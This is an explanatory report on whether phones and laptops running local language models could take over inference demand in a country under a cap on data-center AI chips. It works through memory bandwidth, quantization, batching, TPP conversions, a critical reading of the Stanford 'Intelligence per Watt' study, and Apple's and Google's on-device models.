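# On-device AI inference under caps on data-center chips

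## What an accelerator cap limits, and how a device runs a model

On-device inference means running a trained AI model on hardware that the user owns or carries, such as a phone, a laptop or a car. Inference is the step in which a model produces an output, after a developer has set the model's internal numbers in training. Most inference today happens in data centers on accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's H100 that are built for AI calculations. An accelerator cap would be a legal limit on the number of these chips, or their total computing capacity, that a country may hold or import. If a cap fixes a country's stock of accelerators while its demand for inference keeps growing, can the chips that people already own serve part of that demand?

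Many newer phones and laptops contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed to run AI models at low power. The graphics processors in better laptops and desktops can run models too. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies much the same question as this report, but for a world without caps, in which cloud companies cannot build fast enough. It counts a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, the internal numbers, or weights, used to produce a single piece of text. Its cloud models have at least 100 billion parameters. The gap in size comes from the hardware, and most of this section is about why.

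### What a cap counts, and whether one exists

A cap on accelerators has to define which chips count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, Shavit (2023) distinguishes specialized accelerators with fast links between chips from consumer graphics processors with slower links, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. This distinction makes sense for training, because a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips that must exchange data constantly for weeks.

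Inference needs far less of that exchange. Shavit concedes that consumer graphics processors can run a trained model once somebody has a copy of its weights. The proposal deliberately excludes personal devices because policing their use at the hardware level would mean surveillance of citizens' own computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. A cap with the same scope would leave inference on personal hardware legal and uncounted.

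A cap can limit either the number of chips or their total capacity. A limit on the number of chips is easier to check, but a country could get around much of it by replacing old accelerators with newer, faster ones. Capacity is the more natural thing to limit, but this requires a unit to measure it.

No international cap of this kind appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The nearest precedent is a US rule from January 2025, under which BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, set allocations of computing capacity by country. BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, and governments have not moved toward a cap. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that even the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of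 reach. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official said the same month that Washington would press G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. An international cap would presumably need such a body to count accelerators.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19 but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US Treasury Secretary said they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not cover chip stocks, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development. The limits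 would be based on measurements of the models themselves, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Such limits would not restrict how many accelerators a company could buy.

Existing US controls rely on licensing. The Treasury Secretary said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under license, and that they have ordered few of them while China builds its own. Since November 19, another US rule has required a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's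 client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These licenses slow the flow of American chips but don't cap China's total stock, because Chinese factories add chips without needing an American license. A true cap would have to count Chinese-made chips as well.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. For each token, the chip multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, or about two operations per weight. A model with 8 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. If each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, the model occupies 16 gigabytes of memory.

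A model produces an answer in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for every token. A prompt of 3,000 tokens takes about 48 trillion operations on the 8-billion-parameter model. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.05 seconds. The H100's memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second) is about 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching the 16 gigabytes of weights takes a tenth of that time. The speed of prefill therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

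Then the model starts to write, and the balance flips. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip cannot work on them together. For every single token it has to fetch all the active weights again, and it uses each of them only once before moving on. On the H100, the arithmetic for one token takes about 16 millionths of a second, while fetching the weights takes nearly 5 thousandths, some 300 times as long. The arithmetic units spend nearly all that time waiting for data. This phase, called decoding, gives a simple ceiling for a single user:

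tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

For the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, the H100's ceiling is 3,350 ÷ 16, or about 209 tokens per second. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured machines with bandwidths from 546 gigabytes per second (Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end laptops and desktops) to 8 terabytes per second (Nvidia's B200). The M4 Max's ceiling for the same model is 34 tokens per second, or around 25 words. That is much faster than people read, so a person chatting with the model may not notice the difference. The difference matters more for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, because 5,000 tokens take about two and a half minutes at that rate.

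Actual speeds fall below the ceiling, partly because the chip must read the key-value cache along with the weights. This cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at each step. It grows with the conversation. For Llama-3.1-8B it takes about 0.13 megabytes per token, which is negligible for a short question but reaches about 13 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, nearly as much as the weights.

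Speculative decoding partly gets around the ceiling. A much smaller model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. The chip gets several tokens from one reading of the weights when the predictions are good, but does extra work for little gain when they are poor.

The formula's use of active weights, rather than total weights, matters for devices. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, whose weights are divided into groups, with each token passing through only a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B, an early model of this type, has 47 billion weights but uses about 12.9 billion per token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that speed and power depend on the active weights, while storage depends on the total. The device must hold all 47 billion because the next token may use different groups.

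### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization makes a model smaller and faster to run by storing each weight with fewer bits. Training usually leaves weights in a 16-bit format. To reduce them to 4 bits, a program divides the weights into small blocks, finds a scale factor for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 permitted levels. To use a weight, the chip multiplies its level by the block's scale factor, which gives a value close to the original.

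Since the formula divides bandwidth by bytes, halving the bits doubles the ceiling. For Mixtral-8x7B on the M4 Max, leaving aside the scale factors and the cache, the arithmetic gives:

| Bits per weight | Storage for all weights | Read per token | Ceiling at 546 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94 GB | 25.8 GB | 21 tokens/s |
| 8 | 47 GB | 12.9 GB | 42 tokens/s |
| 4 | 23.5 GB | 6.5 GB | 85 tokens/s |

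Whether a device can run a model at all often depends on whether the model fits in its memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues state that the 4-bit Mixtral fits in the 24 gigabytes of a Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation graphics card. It does, but with only half a gigabyte left for the scale factors, the cache and everything else. Their other example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on an M4 Max, has more room. The model's 120 billion weights would need 240 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 60 at 4 bits, and the M4 Max comes with up to 128 gigabytes of memory.

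Quantization reduces accuracy because rounding shifts every weight a little, and the errors add up through the layers of the model. The loss is usually hard to detect at 8 bits, depends on the model and the method at 4 bits, and tends to grow quickly below 4 bits. Quantization also speeds up reading prompts less than writing answers, because many chips expand the weights back to 16 bits before they multiply, so the number of operations stays the same.

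### One reading of the weights, many users

Data centers can also use batching, which personal devices can seldom do. An accelerator's arithmetic units are almost idle while it generates an answer for a single user, so the operator processes requests from many users together. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of every user's answer. Batching is the main reason one accelerator can serve many users.

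Batching greatly increases output even though each user's conversation needs its own cache. For example, one H100 might run Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits for 100 users, each with a conversation of 2,000 tokens. At every step the chip reads 16 gigabytes of weights and about 26 gigabytes of cache, which it can do 79 times per second. Each user therefore gets up to 79 tokens per second, and the chip generates about 7,900 in total, 38 times the roughly 206 it would generate for a single user. Even then, it uses only about an eighth of its arithmetic capacity.

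The M4 Max, by comparison, runs the same model for its one owner at 34 tokens per second. The H100 has six times the bandwidth but delivers more than 230 times the output. The ratio is still about 60 if the laptop uses a 4-bit version of the model and the accelerator does not. These figures are ceilings that neither machine would reach in practice, but the order of magnitude matters for a capped country, because a personal device replaces a much smaller share of an accelerator than its own speed would suggest.

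A laptop can batch requests. A program that runs several tasks at once could fill a small batch, as could a family or an office sharing one desktop. But one person usually makes one request at a time, and the device has limited spare memory for other people's caches.

Any comparison between devices and data centers therefore depends on the batch size it assumes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran their main measurements one query at a time to isolate the efficiency of each chip and model. They also simulated routing, in which software sends each request to either a local model or the cloud, and used a batch of 16 for the cloud baseline. That is fairer than a batch of one but still modest, since going from 16 users to 100 in the example above would triple the H100's output.

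In a mixture-of-experts model, each token needs only a few groups of the model's weights. A chip serving one user reads only those groups at each step, but a chip serving 100 users ends up reading most of the model, because their tokens go to different groups. A device with plenty of memory therefore gets much of the design's benefit with a single user, whereas a data center needs large batches so that many tokens share each read.

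### TOPS, TPP and the H100-equivalent

Makers of phones and laptops advertise their NPUs in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The figure depends on the size of the numbers involved, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. NPU figures are mostly for 8-bit numbers, while accelerator figures are often for 16-bit ones.

US export rules correct for this with Total Processing Performance, or TPP, which multiplies the operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 at 16 bits:

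990 TFLOP/s × 16 bits = 15,840 TPP

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second on numbers with a fractional part) multiplied by the length of those numbers in bits. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is 990 × 16, or 15,840. At 8 bits the H100 does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the product is about the same. The formal definition counts multiply-accumulate operations, each one multiplication plus one addition, and doubles them. The H100 does 495 trillion of these per second at 16 bits, which also gives 15,840. A TPP of 15,840 is one H100-equivalent, a unit that one draft treaty on superintelligence also uses. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster, which is about 758 H100s.

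Converting a device into this unit takes some care because TPP uses non-sparse figures. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when a model's weights follow a set pattern, typically two zeros in every four weights, which doubles the chip's theoretical speed. Most models' weights don't follow that pattern, but device makers often advertise the doubled, "sparse" figure. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 does too, listing 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. An NPU sold as 50 TOPS at 8 bits has a TPP of 400 if that figure is non-sparse and 200 if it is sparse. One H100-equivalent would take 40 such chips in the first case and 79 in the second.

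A larger problem is that TPP doesn't measure how much memory a chip has or how fast the chip can read it. If a laptop with that 50-TOPS NPU and a memory bandwidth of 130 gigabytes per second runs the 8-billion model at 4 bits, it can write at most 32 tokens per second. Writing at that rate takes about half a trillion operations per second, one percent of the NPU's advertised figure. A faster NPU would shorten the wait before the answer begins, because reading the prompt depends on arithmetic speed, but it wouldn't speed up the answer itself.

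A cap set in TPP also doesn't account for differences in memory between accelerators. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35, which raises its maximum writing speed by 43 percent. Its larger memory can also hold more users' caches. A country under such a cap could therefore get noticeably more inference from the same allowance by choosing chips with more and faster memory, even without moving any requests to phones or laptops.

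## The Stanford study: how many requests local models can answer

A device can replace a data center for a given request only if its smaller model gives a good enough answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, have made the most extensive attempt to measure how often that happens. They published their study in November 2025, and the latest version, from 2026, includes a test of batching, which they had originally postponed.

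### The queries and the grading

The team collected just over a million queries. Half a million are real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat dataset. Another half million come from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions in fields such as mathematics and physics. The rest are exam questions: 12,000 from MMLU Pro, which offers ten possible answers to each question, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. The team removed duplicates, garbled prompts, non-English chat prompts and very long queries. Each query in the main study is a single question with no follow-up, but a small later test used multi-turn tasks.

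More than 20 open models from four families answered the requests: Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0. The team compared them with three leading cloud models of October 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hardware ranged from an Apple Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip and two Nvidia workstation cards to data-center accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova. The team also tried an iPhone.

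The definition of success depends on the dataset. For the exam questions, the model has to pick the right option. For NaturalReasoning, a second language model checks the answer against a reference. Chat prompts usually have no correct answer, so a judge model compares the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. A win or a tie counts as a success.

In their blog summary, Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the opponents in the chat test, but their paper names Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B is the weaker opponent, averaging 71.8 percent on the three datasets with reference answers, against 77.9 percent for GPT-5.

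### From 23 to 71 percent

The best single local model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3 percent of the queries. The best local model from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded on 48.7 percent, and the best from 2023, Mixtral-8x7B, on 23.2 percent.

Part of this rise comes from bigger machines. The study paired the 2023 model with a workstation card that has 24 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-OSS-120B with a Mac Studio that has 128. GPT-OSS-20B, which would fit on the older card, averages 66.7 percent, so the success rate nearly tripled in two years even with memory held at 24 gigabytes. Most people's computers can't hold GPT-OSS-120B, so this comparison is more relevant to ordinary laptops. Among smaller models, Qwen3-14B averages 60.0 percent, Qwen3-8B 57.5 and Qwen3-4B 49.6.

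Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that quantization lowers these scores by about 2.5 percentage points each time the bits per weight are halved. On SuperGPQA, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5 percent at 16 bits to 49.0 at 4 bits. That was still slightly better than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which scored 48.5 and takes up about the same memory. An owner with limited memory is therefore better off quantizing a larger model than running a smaller one at full precision.

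### Why 88.7 percent is an upper bound

If each query goes to whichever local model answers it best, the success rate rises to 88.7 percent, the study's best-known figure. The table gives the breakdown, with the best single cloud model for comparison.

| Dataset | Queries | GPT-OSS-120B alone | Best local model for each query | Best single cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 500,000 | 89.2% | 97.8% | 89.5% |
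| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 65.0% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| MMLU Pro | 12,000 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,500 | 55.3% | 77.0% | 66.5% |

In the fourth column, a query counts as answered if any of the 20 models answered it correctly. A user couldn't pick out the correct response without already knowing the answer, and the device would have to store all 20 models. Luck also raises the figure. On a test with ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Luck adds much less than that for real models, which know a good deal and tend to miss the same questions.

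On three of the four datasets, the local pool even beats the cloud. The authors attribute this to the size of the pool, which had more than 20 local models against only three cloud models. The research blog of Graphcore, an AI chip maker, criticizes the same imbalance and adds that running several models on one device with a good router is an unsolved engineering problem. The comparison may be even more lopsided, because on those three datasets the paper's "cloud routing" scores are identical to those of the best single cloud model. Choosing among the three cloud models for each query would almost certainly have scored higher, so it looks as if only the local scores reflect a choice of model for each query.

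The NaturalReasoning figure is also in doubt. At least one local model could solve 88.3 percent of the dataset's questions according to the main results, but 63.0 percent according to an appendix. The overall figure appears to be a plain average of the four datasets, so using 63.0 percent would lower it from about 89 to about 83 percent.

WildChat scores probably don't measure whatever makes people pay for GPT-5, since GPT-OSS-120B, a free model, scores 89.2 percent and GPT-5 only 81.9. The grading may also explain some of the difference between the chat and reasoning results. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model succeeded on 98.9 percent of the chat prompts but on only 40.8 percent of the NaturalReasoning questions. The reasoning questions are harder, but they also have a reference answer that a fluent wrong reply won't match.

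The 71.3 percent for a single model is therefore a better starting point than 88.7 percent, and the figure for a computer with ordinary memory is closer to 60 or 65 percent. These percentages cover only single questions, so they are of little use for judging coding agents and other long tasks, which use far more tokens per request.

### Routing

No local model can handle every request, so routing software decides which ones go to the data center. One kind of router converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks up how well each model did on similar queries. Another uses a small language model to make the choice. A cascade has a small model answer first and passes the query to a larger model only if the answer looks unreliable. Cascades waste some work on hard queries, but when the small model runs on the user's device, the wasted work delays the answer without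 using data-center accelerator time, which could suit a country under a chip cap.

A router can err by sending an easy query to the data center, which wastes accelerator time, or by keeping a hard query on the device, which gives the user a bad answer.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. Four small models (Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, and GPT-OSS-20B) ran on M4 Max machines, one query at a time. Qwen3-235B ran on Nvidia H200s in batches of 16. The team compared several routers with a baseline that sent everything to the large model:

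| Router | Energy saved | Compute saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The second row is the first multiplied by 0.8. In the simulation, small models can answer 80.7 percent of the queries, and an 80-percent router recognizes four-fifths of those. Every query it misjudges goes to the large model, so the simulation includes only mistakes that don't harm answer quality. The study's claim that quality holds up is therefore an assumption. If a real router also misjudged a fifth of the hard queries, nearly 4 percent of all queries would go to a small model that couldn't handle them.

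It isn't clear that 80 percent is realistic either. The study cites RouteLLM, an earlier routing system, for accuracies of 70 to 85 percent, but the study's appendix describes RouteLLM's 85 percent as a reduction in cost.

The savings are large mainly because small models need much less computing, as the authors point out. Where the small models run matters far less. If the baseline takes 100 units of computing, the 80-percent router reduces the total to 38.2 units. The large model still answers about 35.4 percent of the queries, which takes about 35 units if every query needs the same amount of computing. The small models therefore answer nearly two-thirds of the queries with about 3 units.

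A data center could cut its load from 100 units to about 38 by running those small models itself. Moving them to people's computers would then lower the load from 38 to about 35. Hard queries probably take more computing than average, which would make the devices' contribution even smaller. The cost column roughly reflects a data center running the small models itself, because the team priced them at what cloud hosts charge. At those prices, Qwen3-14B cost $0.124 per million output tokens and Qwen3-235B cost $0.88.

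So a country under a chip cap can get most of the benefit of routing inside the data center. Devices look much more useful if operators would otherwise send every request to their largest model.

### Energy per answer

The study takes its title from intelligence per watt, the share of queries a model answers correctly divided by the average power the chip draws. By this measure, the best pairing of local model and chip improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. By the study's estimate, better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

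The measure leaves out time, so two machines that draw the same power and answer equally well get the same score even if one takes ten times as long. Accuracy per joule accounts for time because it divides by the energy used for each query. The choice of measure matters in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compared the energy that several desktop machines used for one fixed job with GPT-OSS-120B. The M4 Max wrote its answer faster than Nvidia's GB10, but the GB10 read the prompt so much faster that it finished sooner and used less energy.

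When both chips handle one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 gets 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per joule. SambaNova's SN40L gets 6.5 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. SambaNova supported the study, as did IBM, whose models the team tested.

Data centers rarely handle one query at a time, though. In the batching test, the team ran Qwen3-8B on a B200 with batches of up to 64. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Measured in accuracy per joule, that is 104.93 × 10⁻⁵ for the batched B200, against 3.80 × 10⁻⁵ for the M4 Max with the same model:

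104.93 ÷ 3.80 = 27.6

The data center is therefore ahead by about 28 to 1, mostly because of batching, which accounts for a factor of nearly 12. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about 31 to 1.

### The Mac's power figures

These ratios depend on how much power the Mac drew, and the study's power figures look too high. Dividing a model's accuracy by its accuracy per watt gives the power. For Qwen3-8B on the M4 Max, that is 0.575 ÷ 0.00163, or 353 watts. The other three Qwen3 models give almost exactly the same result. For other tests, the study reports 240 to 305 watts for the machine.

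Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives a maximum of 145 watts for an M4 Max model, measured at the wall for the whole computer. That model has 32 graphics cores, and the 128-gigabyte version has 40. Even if all the power scaled with core count, the 40-core version would reach only about 181 watts. The Stanford paper describes its readings as covering only the graphics processor, so they should be lower than Apple's.

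A developer's post on Apple's forum, *Powermetrics GPU power vs system DC power discrepancy on M4 Max*, also gives reason to doubt the 353-watt figure. Under a heavy load, the measuring tool that the Stanford team used showed the graphics processor's power rising by 65 watts, while the whole system's power draw rose by 179 watts. This is one person's measurement, but both numbers are far below 353. The team's measuring guide, Hazy Research's *Platform Support*, describes a broader method for Macs that adds up the power used by the main processor, the graphics processor and the neural engine, but that wouldn't explain 353 watts either.

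The published figures imply that the Mac took about 43 seconds per query. If the timings are right and only the power is wrong, the Mac would have used about 6,200 joules per query at 145 watts.

| Qwen3-8B | Energy per query | Compared with a batched B200 |
|---|---|---|
| M4 Max, published figures | 15,100 J | 28 times |
| M4 Max at 145 W | 6,200 J | 11 times |
| B200, one query at a time | 6,449 J | 12 times |
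| B200, 64 queries at a time | 548 J | 1 |

With the correction, the two chips are about even without batching, and the batched B200 is ahead by about 11 to 1. The B200 figures exclude the rest of the server and the cooling, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller still.

The error would also affect the trend over time. The 5.3-fold improvement assumes that the M4 Max draws about 171 watts when running GPT-OSS-120B, which is plausible for the machine. But the study reports 268 watts for the same model and machine in its multi-turn test, which would reduce the improvement to about 3.4-fold.

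Nobody appears to have published an independent repetition of the full study. The author of a personal blog post, *Hazy Research* (2025), installed the team's code on a workstation with an older Nvidia card, a far smaller exercise. The newer energy comparisons from 2026 mostly rely on estimates:

- *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) put cloud models at 1.6 watt-hours per query and much larger local models on a Mac Studio Ultra at 5.9 to 10.3. The authors assumed 140 watts for the Mac and took the cloud figure from other literature.
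- *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) found that Nvidia's L4, a small data-center card, used 2.4 times as much energy per token as an Apple M2 Pro when neither machine batched. The authors expect this advantage to largely disappear once servers batch requests.
- *GreenBench* (2026) comes out in favor of the Mac, but its lowest energy figures rest on a reading of 0.47 watts for an M4 Pro chip running a language model. The authors' own estimate for the whole computer is 8 to 12 watts.

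The first two agree with the Stanford result that batching gives data centers the advantage. None of them settles its size.

### Why a cap changes the question

A cap limits accelerators but not electricity, so a Mac that answers a query frees a B200 for other work even if the Mac uses 28 times as much energy. The extra energy is small for the Mac's owner. Even at the published figure, 20 queries a day would use 84 watt-hours, about as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in eight hours. If Macs answered all 80.2 million queries in the routing simulation with Qwen3-8B, they would draw about 14 megawatts on average. That is not negligible, but a country short of chips might willingly accept it.

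Under a cap, the important measure is the accelerator time each local query frees. A B200 serving 64 Qwen3-8B queries at once uses about 0.6 seconds of accelerator time per query (548 joules ÷ 883 watts). The Mac takes 43 seconds per query, so one B200 does the work of about 69 Macs running continuously. An error in the Mac's power reading doesn't affect this ratio, because it cancels out when the time is calculated.

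The Mac's time of 43 seconds may overstate its speed, however. Without batching, the B200 took about 25 seconds, so it was only 1.7 times as fast as the Mac, although its memory bandwidth is nearly 15 times as high. Software overhead on the B200 could explain some of this discrepancy. But the Mac may also have generated shorter answers or run a more heavily quantized model, in which case one B200 would replace more than 69 Macs on equal work.

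Newer speed measurements suggest that one AMD accelerator would match between about 23 and 210 Macs. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI300X* reports 8,067 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B on one accelerator, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Users who submitted results to oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8* ran the same model on an M4 Max Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. At the speeds they measured, the Mac would need about 27 seconds for one such job. The estimate of 23 Macs applies if SemiAnalysis' figure includes prompt tokens, and the estimate of 210 applies if it counts only the answer. For AMD's newer MI355X, SemiAnalysis reports 38,497 tokens per second, nearly five times as many.

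Batching on the Mac itself helps only a little. In the oMLX results, running eight requests at once raised total output from 75 to about 152 tokens per second, so each request ran at about a quarter of the speed it would have had alone. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture of experts, a design that gains little from small batches.

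## Phones: the models built in by Apple and Google

Far more people own a phone than a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, but a phone can only run much smaller models. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 gigabytes of memory and a Galaxy S24 Ultra has 12, and the model has to share that memory with the operating system and any open apps. The models that Apple and Google build into phones therefore use at most about 4 billion parameters per token.

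### What runs on the phone and what goes to a server

In June 2026, Apple announced five models that it had built with Google. Two of them run on the user's device. The smaller one, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, as its 2025 predecessor did. Apple rounded the predecessor's weights to 2 bits each, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025), so they would take up about 0.75 gigabytes. Such coarse rounding normally makes a model much less accurate. Apple simulated the rounding during training, which lets a model adjust to it.

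The larger device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active, depending on the task. Apple offers it only on its most capable devices. At 4 bits each, 20 billion parameters would fill 10 gigabytes, more than an iPhone 16 Pro's memory. Apple therefore keeps the model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and copies only the parts it needs into memory.

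This wouldn't work with an ordinary mixture of experts, because each token may need different experts (groups of weights). If a phone had to copy 1 gigabyte of experts for every token, and its flash storage delivered 3 gigabytes per second, it would write three tokens per second. AFM 3 Core Advanced chooses its experts while it reads the prompt and chooses again only occasionally. A large share of its experts stay in memory permanently. While it writes, it runs like an ordinary model of up to 4 billion parameters, but different prompts can draw on different parts of its 20 billion parameters.

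There is little independent evidence on this approach so far. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model stored in flash that generated text on one iPhone. The paper notes that it does not show that the approach saves energy, or that the model answers as well as a smaller one that fits in memory.

Apple's other three models run on Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that, according to the company, never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple. AFM 3 Cloud handles general requests, and a second model creates and edits images. Both run on Apple's own chips. The third, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks where it operates other software. It runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google Cloud, which 9to5Mac reports is the first time Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to another company's infrastructure.

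In a country under a cap, an iPhone's hardest requests would still run on chips that any cap would cover. A cap might not cover the Apple chips in the other servers, because they belong to the same family as the chips in Macs.

Apple's published tests don't show how much work the phone could take over from the servers. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its predecessor on 45.6 percent of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3 percent. The server model improved more, with graders preferring it in 64.7 percent of comparisons and its predecessor in 8.7 percent. Apple compared its phone models only with its own earlier software, so it isn't clear how far they trail the server models. The detailed results for AFM 3 Core Advanced cover spoken voices and dictation, and improvements in those don't replace the work of a chatbot in a data center.

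Google's built-in model for Android is Gemini Nano. The Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 have its third version, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). The fourth, which Google planned to launch later in 2026, comes in two sizes, Fast and Full. Google built them on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, open models with roughly 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, these would need at least 1 and 2 gigabytes of memory. The smaller size is three times as fast as the larger. Both accept text, images and audio, according to Android Developers.

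Google claims that the new model is up to four times as fast as the last one and uses up to 60 percent less battery. According to Android Authority, these figures apply to the Fast version running on the phone's TPU, Google's name for its AI chip. The Gemini chatbot runs in Google's data centers.

Long conversations are a problem for any phone model because the key-value cache takes up more memory with each token. At the 0.13 megabytes per token of Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 tokens would need 1.3 gigabytes, more than the weights of Apple's 3-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per weight. Apple reduced the cache of its 2025 model by letting layers share it. Apple's 2026 announcement doesn't give a maximum context length for either phone model.

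### One phone in H100-equivalents

Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the iPhone 16 Pro with a memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second and an NPU of 35 TOPS. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 2 gigabytes, so the phone's bandwidth limits it to 60 ÷ 2, or 30 tokens per second.

If the 35 TOPS refer to 8-bit numbers, as NPU figures usually do, the conversion is:

35 × 8 = 280 TPP

15,840 ÷ 280 = 57 phones per H100

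Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't state the bit width for the 35 TOPS figure. If it were 16 bits, the phone's TPP would be 560, and about 28 phones would match one H100 in TPP.

The H100 has about 56 times the phone's memory bandwidth (3,350 versus 60 GB/s), which is almost the same as the 8-bit ratio. But that ratio reflects their relative speed only if the H100 serves one user at a time. In the batching example above, one H100 generated up to 7,900 tokens per second for 100 users of Llama-3.1-8B. The phone can generate at most 15 tokens per second with the same model at 4 bits, so matching the H100 would take more than 500 phones running continuously. A rule that counted phones by TPP would therefore overstate their capacity for this kind of work about ninefold.

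As with the laptop NPU above, advertised speed has little effect on how fast a phone generates text. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on several small devices. A Hailo-10H, a separate NPU that its maker rates at 40 TOPS, generated 6.9 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi, while an iPhone 16 Pro generated 23 to 40 on its graphics processor. The paper attributes the Hailo's lower speed to its slow memory.

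### The Stanford measurements on an iPhone

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested small models on an iPhone 16 Pro, using a subset of their queries:

| Model | Bits per weight | Correct answers | Seconds per query | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 42.5% | 92.5 | 12.0 W |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 40.5% | 55.2 | 11.0 W |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 38.0% | 36.8 | 9.5 W |
| Gemma3-4B | 4 | 32.0% | 33.5 | 8.8 W |
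| Granite-4.0-h-tiny | 4 | 28.5% | 29.2 | 8.5 W |

The best realistic option is probably Qwen3-4B at 4 bits. It answers 38 percent of the queries correctly, a little over half the share GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly on a Mac in the main study. Even with a perfect router, about three in five of these queries would have to go elsewhere. The paper suggests phones only for the lightest queries.

On the Mac, the same 4-bit model got 44.5 percent right. The phone scored 6.5 points lower, according to the paper, because of the way Apple's software compresses weights and a shortage of memory for the cache. That loss is larger than the one caused by going from 16 bits to 4 on the phone itself, so a model's score on a workstation isn't a safe guide to its score on a phone.

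The 16-bit result looks doubtful. Four billion weights at two bytes each fill all 8 gigabytes of the phone's memory, leaving none for iOS or a cache. The phone may have read some weights from flash storage, but the measured time is only 2.5 times the time at 4 bits, which seems too short for that.

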